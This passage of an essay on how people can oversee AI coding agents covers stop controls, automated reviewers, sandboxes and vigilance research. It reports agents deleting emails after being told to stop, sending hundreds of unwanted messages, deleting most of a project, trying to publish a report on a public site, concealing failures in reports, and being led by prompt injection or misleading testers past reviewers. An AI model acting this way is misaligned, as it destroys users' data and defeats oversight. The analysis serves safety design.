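Part of this problem is easy to fix. Shortly after the incident, OpenClaw released a version that recognised more phrases as orders to stop, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed. It also recognised stop phrases with exclamation marks and in several other languages. But the phrase still had to be the whole message, so the agent might not stop if a frightened user typed a full sentence. A stop button that ends the run directly, whatever the model is doing, would be more dependable.

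Better controls don't help someone who is looking elsewhere, so supporters of this view also need a way to get that person's attention in time to step in, which an alarm can do. The developers in the interviews already treated long run times as a warning sign, and Dhanorkar and colleagues recommend that products display such signals. For an agent working in an inbox, a sudden burst of deletions would be a more direct signal. The alarms would have to be rare, though, or people would start to ignore them as they ignore approval prompts.

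A pause holds the agent until the person arrives. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, returns to manual approval if the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic. A rule that paused the agent after every 20 deletions would have limited Yue's loss to 20 emails, however long she took to reach her computer. But an agent that pauses at midnight may sit idle until morning.

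Undo gives a person time to step in after the agent has acted. Version control does this for code, and a trash folder does it for email. Neither can recall a message that someone has already read. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* mentions a software engineer, Chris Boyd, who gave OpenClaw access to a messaging account and found it had begun sending more than 500 unwanted messages to random contacts. An alarm or a pause might have stopped it, but only after the first few had gone out.

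When even one mistake would be unacceptable and nobody could undo it, a person has to step in before the agent acts, which requires an approval prompt. Anthropic accepts this for some work. In its August announcement, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

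## The view that software should do the routine checking

Supporters of this view argue that software, unlike a tired person, applies the same check to the five-hundredth command as to the first. In Anthropic's own test, its automated reviewer blocked far more planted dangerous commands than people did.

Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's automated reviewer, add that constant requests drive people to remove their own protection. Some Codex users switch to Full Access, which turns the sandbox off. Others write very broad standing rules. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python", which can do almost anything. One settings file always allowed a command that started another agent without any checks.

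In the OpenAI snapshot of 10,000 actions, the automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests that would otherwise have gone to a person and refused the other seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way forward in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. A person would have answered three requests instead of 720, though the snapshot does not show whether all 713 approvals were right.

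Supporters disagree about whether to rely on a second model that judges each action or on fixed limits, such as a sandbox, that need no judgment while the agent runs.

### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

Anthropic designed auto mode for four kinds of failure. The agent might do more than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the reviewer for the first two because it had real examples of them from internal use.

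Every tool call goes through the same sequence, which Anthropic's documentation set out in late 2026:

1. The program applies the user's standing rules. With a few exceptions, a matching rule settles the matter. Auto mode suspends allow rules that would let the agent run any code, such as a rule for all Python commands, because the reviewer would never receive those calls.
2. The program lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project folder. It makes an exception for edits to sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings.
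3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, which mostly means shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network requests.
4. The reviewer gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the call, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. The second look clears most false alarms but also lets through a few more dangerous actions.

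The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file for the agent, and the agent's tool calls except simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to argue for approval, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It does not receive tool output either, because that is where an attacker's text would appear. A separate check scans that output and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

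In Anthropic's tests of other combinations of inputs, the reviewer became worse at catching overreach when it also received explanations and outputs. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Without tool output, the reviewer can't check the basis for some of the agent's actions. For example, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the running jobs and cancels one, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that job's number in the list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against prompt injection, but it has since restored a little context. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the program now runs `git status`, which lists changes that version control has not yet stored, and passes the result to the reviewer.

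The long default list of blocked actions includes mass deletion, data leaks, production deployments and disabling tests that guard security. In March 2026 it also included pushing code straight to a project's main branch, which the defaults now allow. A team that relied on that block would have to add its own rule.

Users can add limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer treats that as a reason to block pushes until the person lifts the limit. But compaction can remove the message, as it removed Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold. Permission given in conversation has to be specific. "You can force-push" does not lift a block on overwriting shared history unless the user names the branch.

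### After a block

Suppose the test database in the invoice task is a file called `test.db`, and the agent tries to delete it with `rm test.db`. No standing rule covers the command, so it goes to the reviewer. The default rules allow ordinary file operations inside the project but block irreversibly deleting files that existed before the session. The user never mentioned the database and no earlier call created it, so the reviewer has good grounds to block the command.

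It could still get this wrong. In many projects, version control ignores the test databases, and `git status` normally leaves ignored files out. The extra context would then contain no sign that the deletion was permanent.

If the reviewer blocks the command, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The agent could rename the old database, for example. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

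After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the program shows an approval prompt. Auto mode resumes if the person approves the action. A run started by a script may have nobody to answer the prompt. In March, Anthropic ended such runs at the threshold. By November the program only refused the action and let the agent continue, so an unattended agent can keep looking for a way past the reviewer.

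A few deletions normally bypass the reviewer. If the program recognises a command to delete the user's home folder or the whole disk, it asks the person directly. In a terminal, the person has two minutes to answer before the program denies the command. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further such commands immediately. The check covers only the standard removal commands and their Windows equivalents, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some commands.

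### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature in which a second Codex agent answers the requests that would otherwise go to the user. The first agent stays in the same sandbox with the same limits.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or that already need approval |
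| Agent's visible explanations | Withheld | Included |
| Tool output | Withheld | Included where relevant |
| Limit on refusals | Three in a row or twenty in a session | Three in a row or ten of the last fifty reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | Prompts the person, if one is present | Ends the turn |
| `rm test.db` | Goes to the reviewer | Runs without review |

The last row matters most for the invoice task. Auto-review never receives the deletion, because Codex runs commands inside the project folder without asking.

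Codex's reviewer has more information about the actions it does receive. It can check whether a job number appeared in an earlier output, and it can occasionally look something up. But an attacker's text can also reach it. Anthropic found that such material made its own reviewer worse, though that may not hold for a different model with different instructions.

OpenAI also makes it harder to overrule a refusal. The user can approve one exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still refuse it.

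Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands without the user's permission. They add that the feature is not meant to stop a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Limits that need no judgment

The operating system enforces a sandbox's boundaries, whatever command the agent uses. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can normally write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. By default, the agent could therefore run `rm test.db` to delete a test database in the project folder. The developer could make the database read-only, but then any test that writes to it would fail.

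The sandbox also has gaps that a user might not expect. According to Anthropic's documentation, it is off by default and covers only shell commands, so the agent's own file tools work outside it. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it unless the user has changed a setting. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside, unless the user has turned on a strict mode. Anthropic says the shell sandbox is not enough by itself for fully unattended runs and suggests adding a container or virtual machine, which encloses the whole agent.

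Narrow credentials limit what the agent can do on other systems. A credential is a password or key that gives access to a service. Deleting a local file doesn't require one, so `rm test.db` would still work. But if the database were on a server, the developer could give the agent an account that can read and add records but can't delete the database. Any attempt by the agent to delete it would then fail.

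Developers also have to keep stronger credentials away from the agent. Claude Code's sandbox can hide chosen password files from shell commands, but not from the agent's file-reading tool. The settings file in call 2 of the invoice task would need a separate rule.

A hard denial is a rule that no approval can override. In Claude Code, a deny rule against `rm` would stop `rm test.db` in every permission mode, but not a Python script that deletes the same file, because the rule matches the text of the command. Anthropic also uses the term "hard denies" for actions the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside, even if the user asks. These are not absolute, because the reviewer still has to recognise that an action is forbidden.

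Snapshots save earlier states so that a person can roll back to them. Claude Code makes one before each user message, but Anthropic notes that the snapshots only track changes made with the agent's file-editing tools. The rewind feature therefore could not restore a database deleted with the shell command `rm test.db`. A backup of the whole disk could, but no backup can undo the leak of a password.

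With their usual settings, none of these measures would save the database. Researchers have proposed moving the protection into the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without approval. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Most came from GitHub, where developers post problems with software. Of all the reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated effect.

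The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled the full set while they checked its output and refined the definitions. One report could have several causes:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action | 130 |
| The model ignored or lost an instruction | 56 |
| The model followed an attacker's instruction | 21 |
| A protective measure failed | 147 |
| Fixed permissions were too loose or too strict | 130 |
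| User review contributed | 105 |

Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 80 reports because the user had set the agent to run without approval, and in 31 because the approval prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files.

Zhong and colleagues blame the 80 cases on excessive prompting, which makes people switch approval off. Supporters of human approval for consequential actions could answer that nobody was asked for approval in those cases, so they are no evidence that human review fails. People rarely report damage that a prompt prevented, so the reports don't show how often review works and can't settle the disagreement.

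Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved damage that nobody could fully repair. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. A rule that relies on the agent to report its own mistakes would therefore miss many of them.

### A filesystem with an undo step

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files that stores the agent's changes separately. The agent can work with the changed files, but the originals stay as they were until the person accepts the changes at the end. If the agent ran `rm test.db`, or deleted the database with a Python script, the file would disappear from the agent's view but remain on the disk.

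YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. If a command does something unexpected, the agent can return to the state before it and try another way. The agent can't accept its own changes on the person's behalf.

Undo does not protect secrets, so YoloFS controls reading separately. When a program tries to open a file in the user's home folder, YoloFS pauses it and prompts the user for a decision. The prompt names the file, which is easier to judge than a command, and the user can save the answer as a rule.

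The researchers tested the design on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three it accepted the changes as normal, including when an installation script overwrote settings files.

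In those three tasks the original files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes. But no person took part in the test, and a tired reviewer might accept them just as the agent did. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to notice.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of requests to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex also averaged 0.4 with its ordinary sandbox, so the reduction depends on the product used for comparison. YoloFS mainly adds to a sandbox the ability to undo changes inside the project. It cannot undo a message the agent has sent or a change to a database on somebody else's server.

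### Whether to trust a model's judgment

Simon Willison has been a persistent critic of using a model as the reviewer. When auto mode launched, he wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that he was unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different decisions. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that predictably restricts files and network connections.

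By August, Willison had come to agree with Anthropic that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He said constant approval requests were "clearly not going to result in safe behavior". But he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's test results, and he worried more about attackers than about accidents.

Willison's example was a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before it runs the tests. The download tool then steals all the data it can reach. Willison was not sure that any version of auto mode could prevent this. The reviewer might block the download, because auto mode's launch rules did not exempt unfamiliar packages that the agent chose. But it would have to decide from a name and a command, without the package's code. In a sandbox that holds no secrets, the tool would find little to steal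 even if nobody recognised the attack.

In his talk *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison also said that he gets "enormous value" from running agents with as few restrictions as possible, though the risks deeply concern him. His later work, described in *136 posts tagged “claude-code”*, includes a design in which the agent stays outside the sandbox and only the code it runs goes inside.

The usual reply is that fixed limits take work to maintain and interfere with the agent's work. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or host computer breaks the isolation. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox did not suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests or stopped a project from building, and repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. In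 another case, a Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

A fixed limit also applies whether or not the user wanted the action, so a person or a model has to interpret the request. For example, deleting `test.db` is a mistake in the invoice task but correct if the developer asked for a clean start.

Exceptions to a sandbox also require judgment. In Claude Code's auto mode, the automated reviewer decides which new network addresses a sandboxed command may reach and whether a failed command may run again outside the sandbox. A user who wants a boundary that does not depend on a model has to turn off these exceptions and accept that some commands will fail.

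OpenAI uses both a sandbox and an automated reviewer for its own staff's agents. It requires Codex to stay in the sandbox, allows known websites, blocks some others, and sends most requests to go outside the sandbox to Auto-review (OpenAI, 2026). If too many harmless requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox first, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them. This setup would limit the damage from Willison's malicious package, but the agent could still delete the test database inside the sandbox. Claude Code's reviewer covers that deletion, but its sandbox, which would limit the package's damage, is off by default.

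## Whether human attention can keep pace with an agent

Under each of the three views, a person still has to check something, whether every risky call, a run in progress or the few calls that software passes on. Whether one person can keep up depends partly on how much there is to check and how long it takes. It also depends on how well people notice rare problems, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s.

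### The arithmetic of a 45-minute run

An agent that works for 45 minutes and makes a tool call every ten seconds makes 270 calls. People in Yan's study took about eight seconds to answer each plain-language prompt, and at that speed a person could review the whole run in 36 minutes. But shell commands are often harder to read, and the person may have to open a file before they can judge one. At 30 seconds per call, the review would take three times as long as the run.

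| Time per decision | One agent (270 calls) | Four agents in parallel (1,080 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 36 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 2 hours 15 minutes | 9 hours |

The ten-second interval is an assumption. Anthropic reports a median turn of about 45 seconds and an average of around ten actions per turn. The pace may therefore be faster, but the two figures come from different samples, and combining a median with an average gives only a rough estimate. If the agent made a call every five seconds, even the eight-second reviewer would need 72 minutes. Eight seconds may also be too short for a good decision, since the people in Yan's study still approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

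If the agent waits for approval before each call, the reviewer never falls behind, but the work slows down. Each call then takes 10 seconds of work and 30 seconds of review, so the 45-minute run takes three hours. If the agent doesn't wait, the run still takes 45 minutes, but a person who spends 30 seconds on each call will have looked at only 90 of the 270 calls by the end. A person watching four such agents will have looked at one call in twelve.

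One quick reviewer could therefore just about keep up with one agent if they did nothing else and stayed as alert at call 250 as they were at call 1.

### Keeping watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test that imitated the job. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step per second, and reported the rare occasions when it skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 per half-hour, so roughly 1% of the movements or slightly fewer were skips.

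*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research for the military's tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later studies, at least half of the decline came within 15 minutes and all of it within 35, so a 45-minute agent run would be long enough for most of it to occur.

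Mackworth also looked for remedies. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered completely. Others had to listen for a telephone call while they watched. They were worse at spotting skips while they waited, but improved sharply once the call came and a voice urged them to try harder. Telling people in advance to be on high alert at a particular time made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) treats the telephone call as an interruption that happened to help, and describes a later experiment in which a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. For someone watching an agent, regular pauses would probably help more than a banner asking them to review carefully.

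The decline may be smaller than people usually assume. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that the loss due to attention was quick but small. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals to tired eyes. He also criticized most experiments for giving participants little or no practice, and noted that few measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began.

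### Missing what is rare

Reviewers may miss a dangerous call because such calls are rare, as well as because of fatigue. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images are more likely to miss a target if it seldom appears. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically lowers false alarms as well as correct detections. This suggests that people demand stronger evidence before reporting a rare target, and that they stop searching sooner.

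Players of an airport-security game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, said players seemed to adjust to how often each item turned up.

That detail matters for agents because irreversible actions come in many kinds. If six equally common kinds made up the 0.8% of tool calls that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's estimate, each would account for about 0.13% of calls, which is within the range that players mostly missed. A developer looking out for deletions could easily overlook a single command that publishes a password. The comparison is rough, since reviewing commands is a different task from searching pictures of suitcases.

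One remedy is to make targets less rare by having software clear the obviously harmless calls before a person reviews the rest. Another is to plant test cases. In search experiments, planted targets with immediate feedback reduced misses, but mainly for targets like the planted ones, so practice at catching harmful deletions might not help a reviewer catch problems with passwords. Training may have a more lasting effect. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first practised with frequent signals did better in later tests, even when signals had become rare.

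### Complacency and losing track

An agent makes decisions, unlike the clock in Mackworth's vigilance experiments, and those decisions are usually right, which gives the person overseeing it a reason to stop checking. Psychologists call this complacency, and it is closely related to automation bias.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and bias in people's use of automation in 2010. They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. A developer who answers an agent's prompts while writing other code is in this position. Setting aside time for review should therefore help more than another training course, though it would use up much of the time the agent saves.

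People overseeing a system can also lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening and what it means. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it by giving people a navigation task with help from an expert system, which later failed. People who had let the system decide understood less of the situation and took longer to make decisions after it failed. The loss was smaller when people had kept some control over the decisions. Mitchell and colleagues expect people who oversee agents to shift in the same way, from actively participating to passively processing information.

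This suggests giving developers real choices during a run, such as which of two designs the agent should build. It also means that the eight or 30 seconds in the table above leave out the time it takes someone who comes back from other work to answer a prompt to find out where the run has got to.

Besides her point about lost skills, Bainbridge made a more basic objection in 1983. If a company uses a machine because it decides faster or better than a person, a person can't check each decision as it happens. They can only judge at a higher level whether the machine's actions are acceptable. On this argument, even a fully alert developer should look at plans, results and unusual actions rather than try to verify all 270 calls.

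### Two causes of a missed danger

A person who approves a dangerous call may have been unable to tell it from a harmless one, or may have had some doubts but been too ready to approve it. A catch rate doesn't show which of these happened, and the two problems need different remedies.

Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity from their criterion for reporting a signal. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that in each case the observer has some amount of evidence that a signal is present. This amount varies, so signals and non-signals form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves. The observer reports a signal only when the evidence exceeds the criterion, *c*.

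For approval prompts, the signal is a dangerous call, and refusing or questioning the call counts as reporting it. Let *H* be the share of dangerous calls that the person stops and *F* the share of harmless calls that they needlessly question. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Then:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *c* means the reviewer is more ready to approve. In the invented example below, a reviewer starts a run fresh and later catches fewer dangerous calls for one reason or the other.

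| Reviewer | Dangerous calls stopped | Harmless calls questioned | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Readier to say yes | 73% | 1% | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Worse at telling calls apart | 73% | 16% | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Both changes let through the same share of dangerous calls, but the developer experiences them differently. A reviewer who has become readier to say yes asks roughly three needless questions in a run of 270 calls, down from 13, which feels like an improvement. A reviewer who has become worse at telling dangerous calls from safe ones asks more than 40.

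If reviewers can't tell dangerous actions from safe ones, they need better information, such as a warning that no backup exists, or fewer calls to review per minute. Clearer prompts help less when reviewers are too ready to say yes. Those reviewers need to expect danger more often or lose less time by refusing. Planted test cases with feedback might lead them to expect danger more often, and an agent that carries on with other work during a check would reduce the time lost.

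Approving an agent's calls readily is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that 0.8% of calls need stopping and that a 30-second check always reveals which. Checking every call then takes about 62 minutes for each one stopped, which is worthwhile only if the average mistake would take more than an hour to fix. Replacing a lost test database might take less time than that, whereas dealing with a leak of customer data would take far more. Klein and Feltmate also describe an analysis of 30 studies in which observers seemed to expect too many signals at first and to respond less as they learned the true rate. A developer who has just seen 200 harmless calls may be making the same adjustment, and a break would not change what they have learned.

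Another, simpler possibility is that the person has stopped looking. Someone who is daydreaming or answering a message makes fewer correct refusals and fewer needless ones. Klein and Feltmate point out that this is hard to tell apart from a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity. The remedy is to get the person's attention back, which neither clearer prompts nor better incentives will do by themselves.

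### Which cause explains the vigilance decrement

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about why detections fall. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the fall to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague attributed it to lower sensitivity. Evidence from the next 15 years mostly supported the criterion explanation. In 1979 Parasuraman narrowed the exceptions to tasks in which events came at a high rate and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

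However, a larger 1995 review by See and colleagues, which combined 138 conditions from 42 studies, found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, including many outside Parasuraman's exceptions.

Thomson and colleagues later argued that many such losses of sensitivity are measurement artifacts. A stricter criterion should reduce both correct detections and false alarms. But people make almost no false alarms in an easy task, so only detections can fall, and calculated sensitivity drops even if actual sensitivity hasn't changed. To test this, the researchers asked people to spot words for four-legged animals and included some lures, which were words for creatures without four legs. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they counted every response. When they counted only responses to targets and lures, where false alarms were common enough to measure, the criterion became stricter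 and sensitivity held steady.

Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but consider it unjustified to rule out a real loss in every situation. They also agree with critics that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier research. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report that initial work with one newer method found evidence for all three causes (a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and lapses of attention), but later studies using it found robust evidence only for the stricter criterion and the lapses. Teichner had rejected signal detection theory for vigilance altogether, partly because there were so few false alarms.

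The evidence now favours criterion shifts and lapses of attention as the usual causes of declining vigilance, with a loss of sensitivity in some demanding tasks. If the same holds for people overseeing agents, better-written prompts will solve only part of the problem. Companies can't settle the matter from their approval logs. Claude Code users approve at least 93% of prompts by either published figure, so needless refusals make up at most 7% of all prompts and probably far less. A rate that low has little room to fall, and the same floor effect misled the vigilance researchers.

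### From a radar screen to a coding agent

Unlike a skip of Mackworth's pointer, an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline over a watch when signals stay visible. The vigilance decrement is therefore a better guide to the risks of watching a run scroll past than to those of approving single calls. Repeated prompts can still wear people down, but through a different process.

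The developer also has more to do than a radar operator. They set the task, know roughly what should happen and may be working on the same files. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance, which is like driving down an empty highway, from sustained attention, which is like driving through a city at rush hour. Following a busy agent is closer to sustained attention, and it may be tiring even if it isn't boring.

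Results from experiments with more complex displays are mixed. In one, people who watched three displays at once began to miss more signals almost from the start. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed a fair number of signals throughout.

Unlike a radar set, an agent can also explain in plain words, when asked, why a command is necessary. This is useful to the developer, but the explanation comes from the system under review. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. A developer who asks whether the old test database is safe to delete needs to see when it was last used, as well as the agent's opinion.

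Other differences make the developer's job harder than the radar operator's:

- Mackworth's participants knew exactly what a skip looked like, but nobody can list every dangerous command in advance.
- The pointer moved once a second. An agent may be silent for a minute and then make five calls at once, and irregular timing made people worse at detecting signals in experiments.
- Practice can make a simple detection task almost automatic, and performance on such tasks stayed stable over a whole session in one experiment. Dangerous calls vary too much for that, apart from a few familiar ones such as `rm`.

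A developer supervising four agents that each make a call every ten seconds sees a new call every 2.5 seconds on average. Parasuraman's analysis put the threshold for a loss of sensitivity at about that rate when people had to compare each event with something in memory. The developer has to compare each command with a remembered plan, and with four agents there are four plans to remember. The experiments used tones and flashes, so the exact threshold won't carry over, but 2.5 seconds is too short to read and judge a command anyway.

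The findings on rare targets, complacency and lost awareness are a better basis for predictions about agents than Mackworth's results, because none of them depends on staring at an almost blank screen. Mackworth's results don't establish that developers are reliable for 30 minutes and unreliable afterwards.

### Finding two calls in 270

Supporters of human approval can reply that nobody needs to read all 270 calls, because only about two would be irreversible at Anthropic's rate of 0.8%. A developer could spend five minutes on each of those two and still have 35 minutes of the run left for other work. On this view, people have enough attention to oversee the agent, but current products waste it.

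The difficulty is then picking out the two irreversible calls. Suppose a filter catches 90% of irreversible calls and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would send the developer about 15 calls per run, usually including both irreversible ones. The developer could spend two minutes on each and finish within the 45 minutes. About one in eight of the calls the developer sees would be irreversible, instead of one in 125, which should weaken the effect of rarity.

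This filter would miss an irreversible call in roughly one run out of five, and the developer can't stop a call that never reaches them. If the developer then recognised 90% of the calls that did arrive, the two together would catch 81% of all irreversible calls. The filter would also interrupt the developer every three minutes on average, and each time they would have to work out again what the agent was doing.

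The 0.8% figure is a rough guide to how many actions need human attention. Many irreversible actions, such as sending an email, are what the user asked for, so harmful ones are rarer still. A filter that flags only irreversible calls would also miss some reversible actions that deserve attention, such as a wrong design decision that the agent builds on for the rest of the run.

### How to measure capacity directly

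To test this directly, researchers could plant dangerous tool calls in recorded runs and have experienced developers oversee the replays. Some developers would approve or refuse each call, while others would watch and be able to stop the run. The replay would continue after a refusal so that everyone saw the same calls. Researchers would vary the interval between calls, the number of agents and the length of the run, and would give some participants their own programming to do at the same time. A developer's capacity would be the fastest rate of calls at which they still stopped, say, 95% of the planted calls without questioning more than an agreed share of the harmless ones.

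To find out why people missed calls, researchers would also need to add lures to the runs. These might be harmless calls that look dangerous, such as deleting a file the agent had created a minute earlier. Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest raising the number of false alarms by changing the instructions, rewards or frequency of targets, so that researchers can measure sensitivity and criterion separately. To test situation awareness, researchers could also pause the replay occasionally and ask participants what the agent was doing and what it would probably do next.

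Running the experiment under realistic conditions would take a lot of developers' time. To estimate a catch rate of about 73% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need around 300 planted calls. At two per run, that is 150 runs, or about 113 developer hours, for each combination of speed, length and number of agents. This estimate is optimistic because it treats every decision as independent, even though each person makes several.

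Planting 20 dangerous calls in each run would reduce the number of runs to 15. It would also make dangerous calls common, removing one of the main reasons people miss them. Klein and Feltmate describe the same conflict between control and realism throughout vigilance research, and they pass on the advice to use a variety of methods. Researchers could use short runs with many planted calls to compare speeds and numbers of agents, then check the most important results in a smaller set of long runs where almost nothing goes wrong.

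## Whether repeated requests wear out the reviewer

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that occurs when people receive many warnings or requests, most of them harmless. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when the requests are approval prompts. Unlike someone watching for a rare signal, the reviewer has to answer every prompt, and the right answer is nearly always yes.

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite this fatigue as one reason for automated review. If people miss dangerous prompts because there are so many, reducing the number should improve their decisions. Otherwise, it will only save time.

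### Three reasons to stop reading

A developer who has approved a test command forty times may not read the next prompt. This could be habituation, a weaker response to a stimulus after repeated exposure, which happens without a decision to pay less attention. It could be overload, if the prompts arrive faster than the developer can think about them. Or the developer may have reasonably concluded from forty harmless requests that the next one isn't worth reading.

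Each cause needs a different remedy. Changing how a prompt looks might counter habituation, but it gives an overloaded developer no extra time. Removing prompts relieves overload. If a developer ignores prompts because almost all of them are harmless, only a larger share of dangerous ones gives them a reason to start reading.

Developers describe habituation, sensible inference and overload. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably. One interviewee stopped caring because the requests were so similar, which could be habituation or a sensible inference. The same person also described overload, saying there was no way to go through all the requests.

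### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for much longer. Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction, and the doctor can override the warning. Reported override rates range from 49% to 96%.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations for alert fatigue, overload and desensitization (their term for declining response to the same alert over time). They used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and 2013.

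Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Those above the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8%, and those below it accepted 26.7%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no difference, so a heavy workload alone did not explain the result.

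The researchers followed six new reminders from the month of their launch and found no sign of desensitization, as acceptance did not start high and then decline. But they cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

These results favour overload over habituation, but they can't distinguish overload from a reasonable response to useless alerts, because a repeated reminder both takes up time and tells the clinician nothing new. The study also compared clinicians with one another and did not test whether the same clinician accepts more reminders after receiving fewer. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance of those could hardly fall further.

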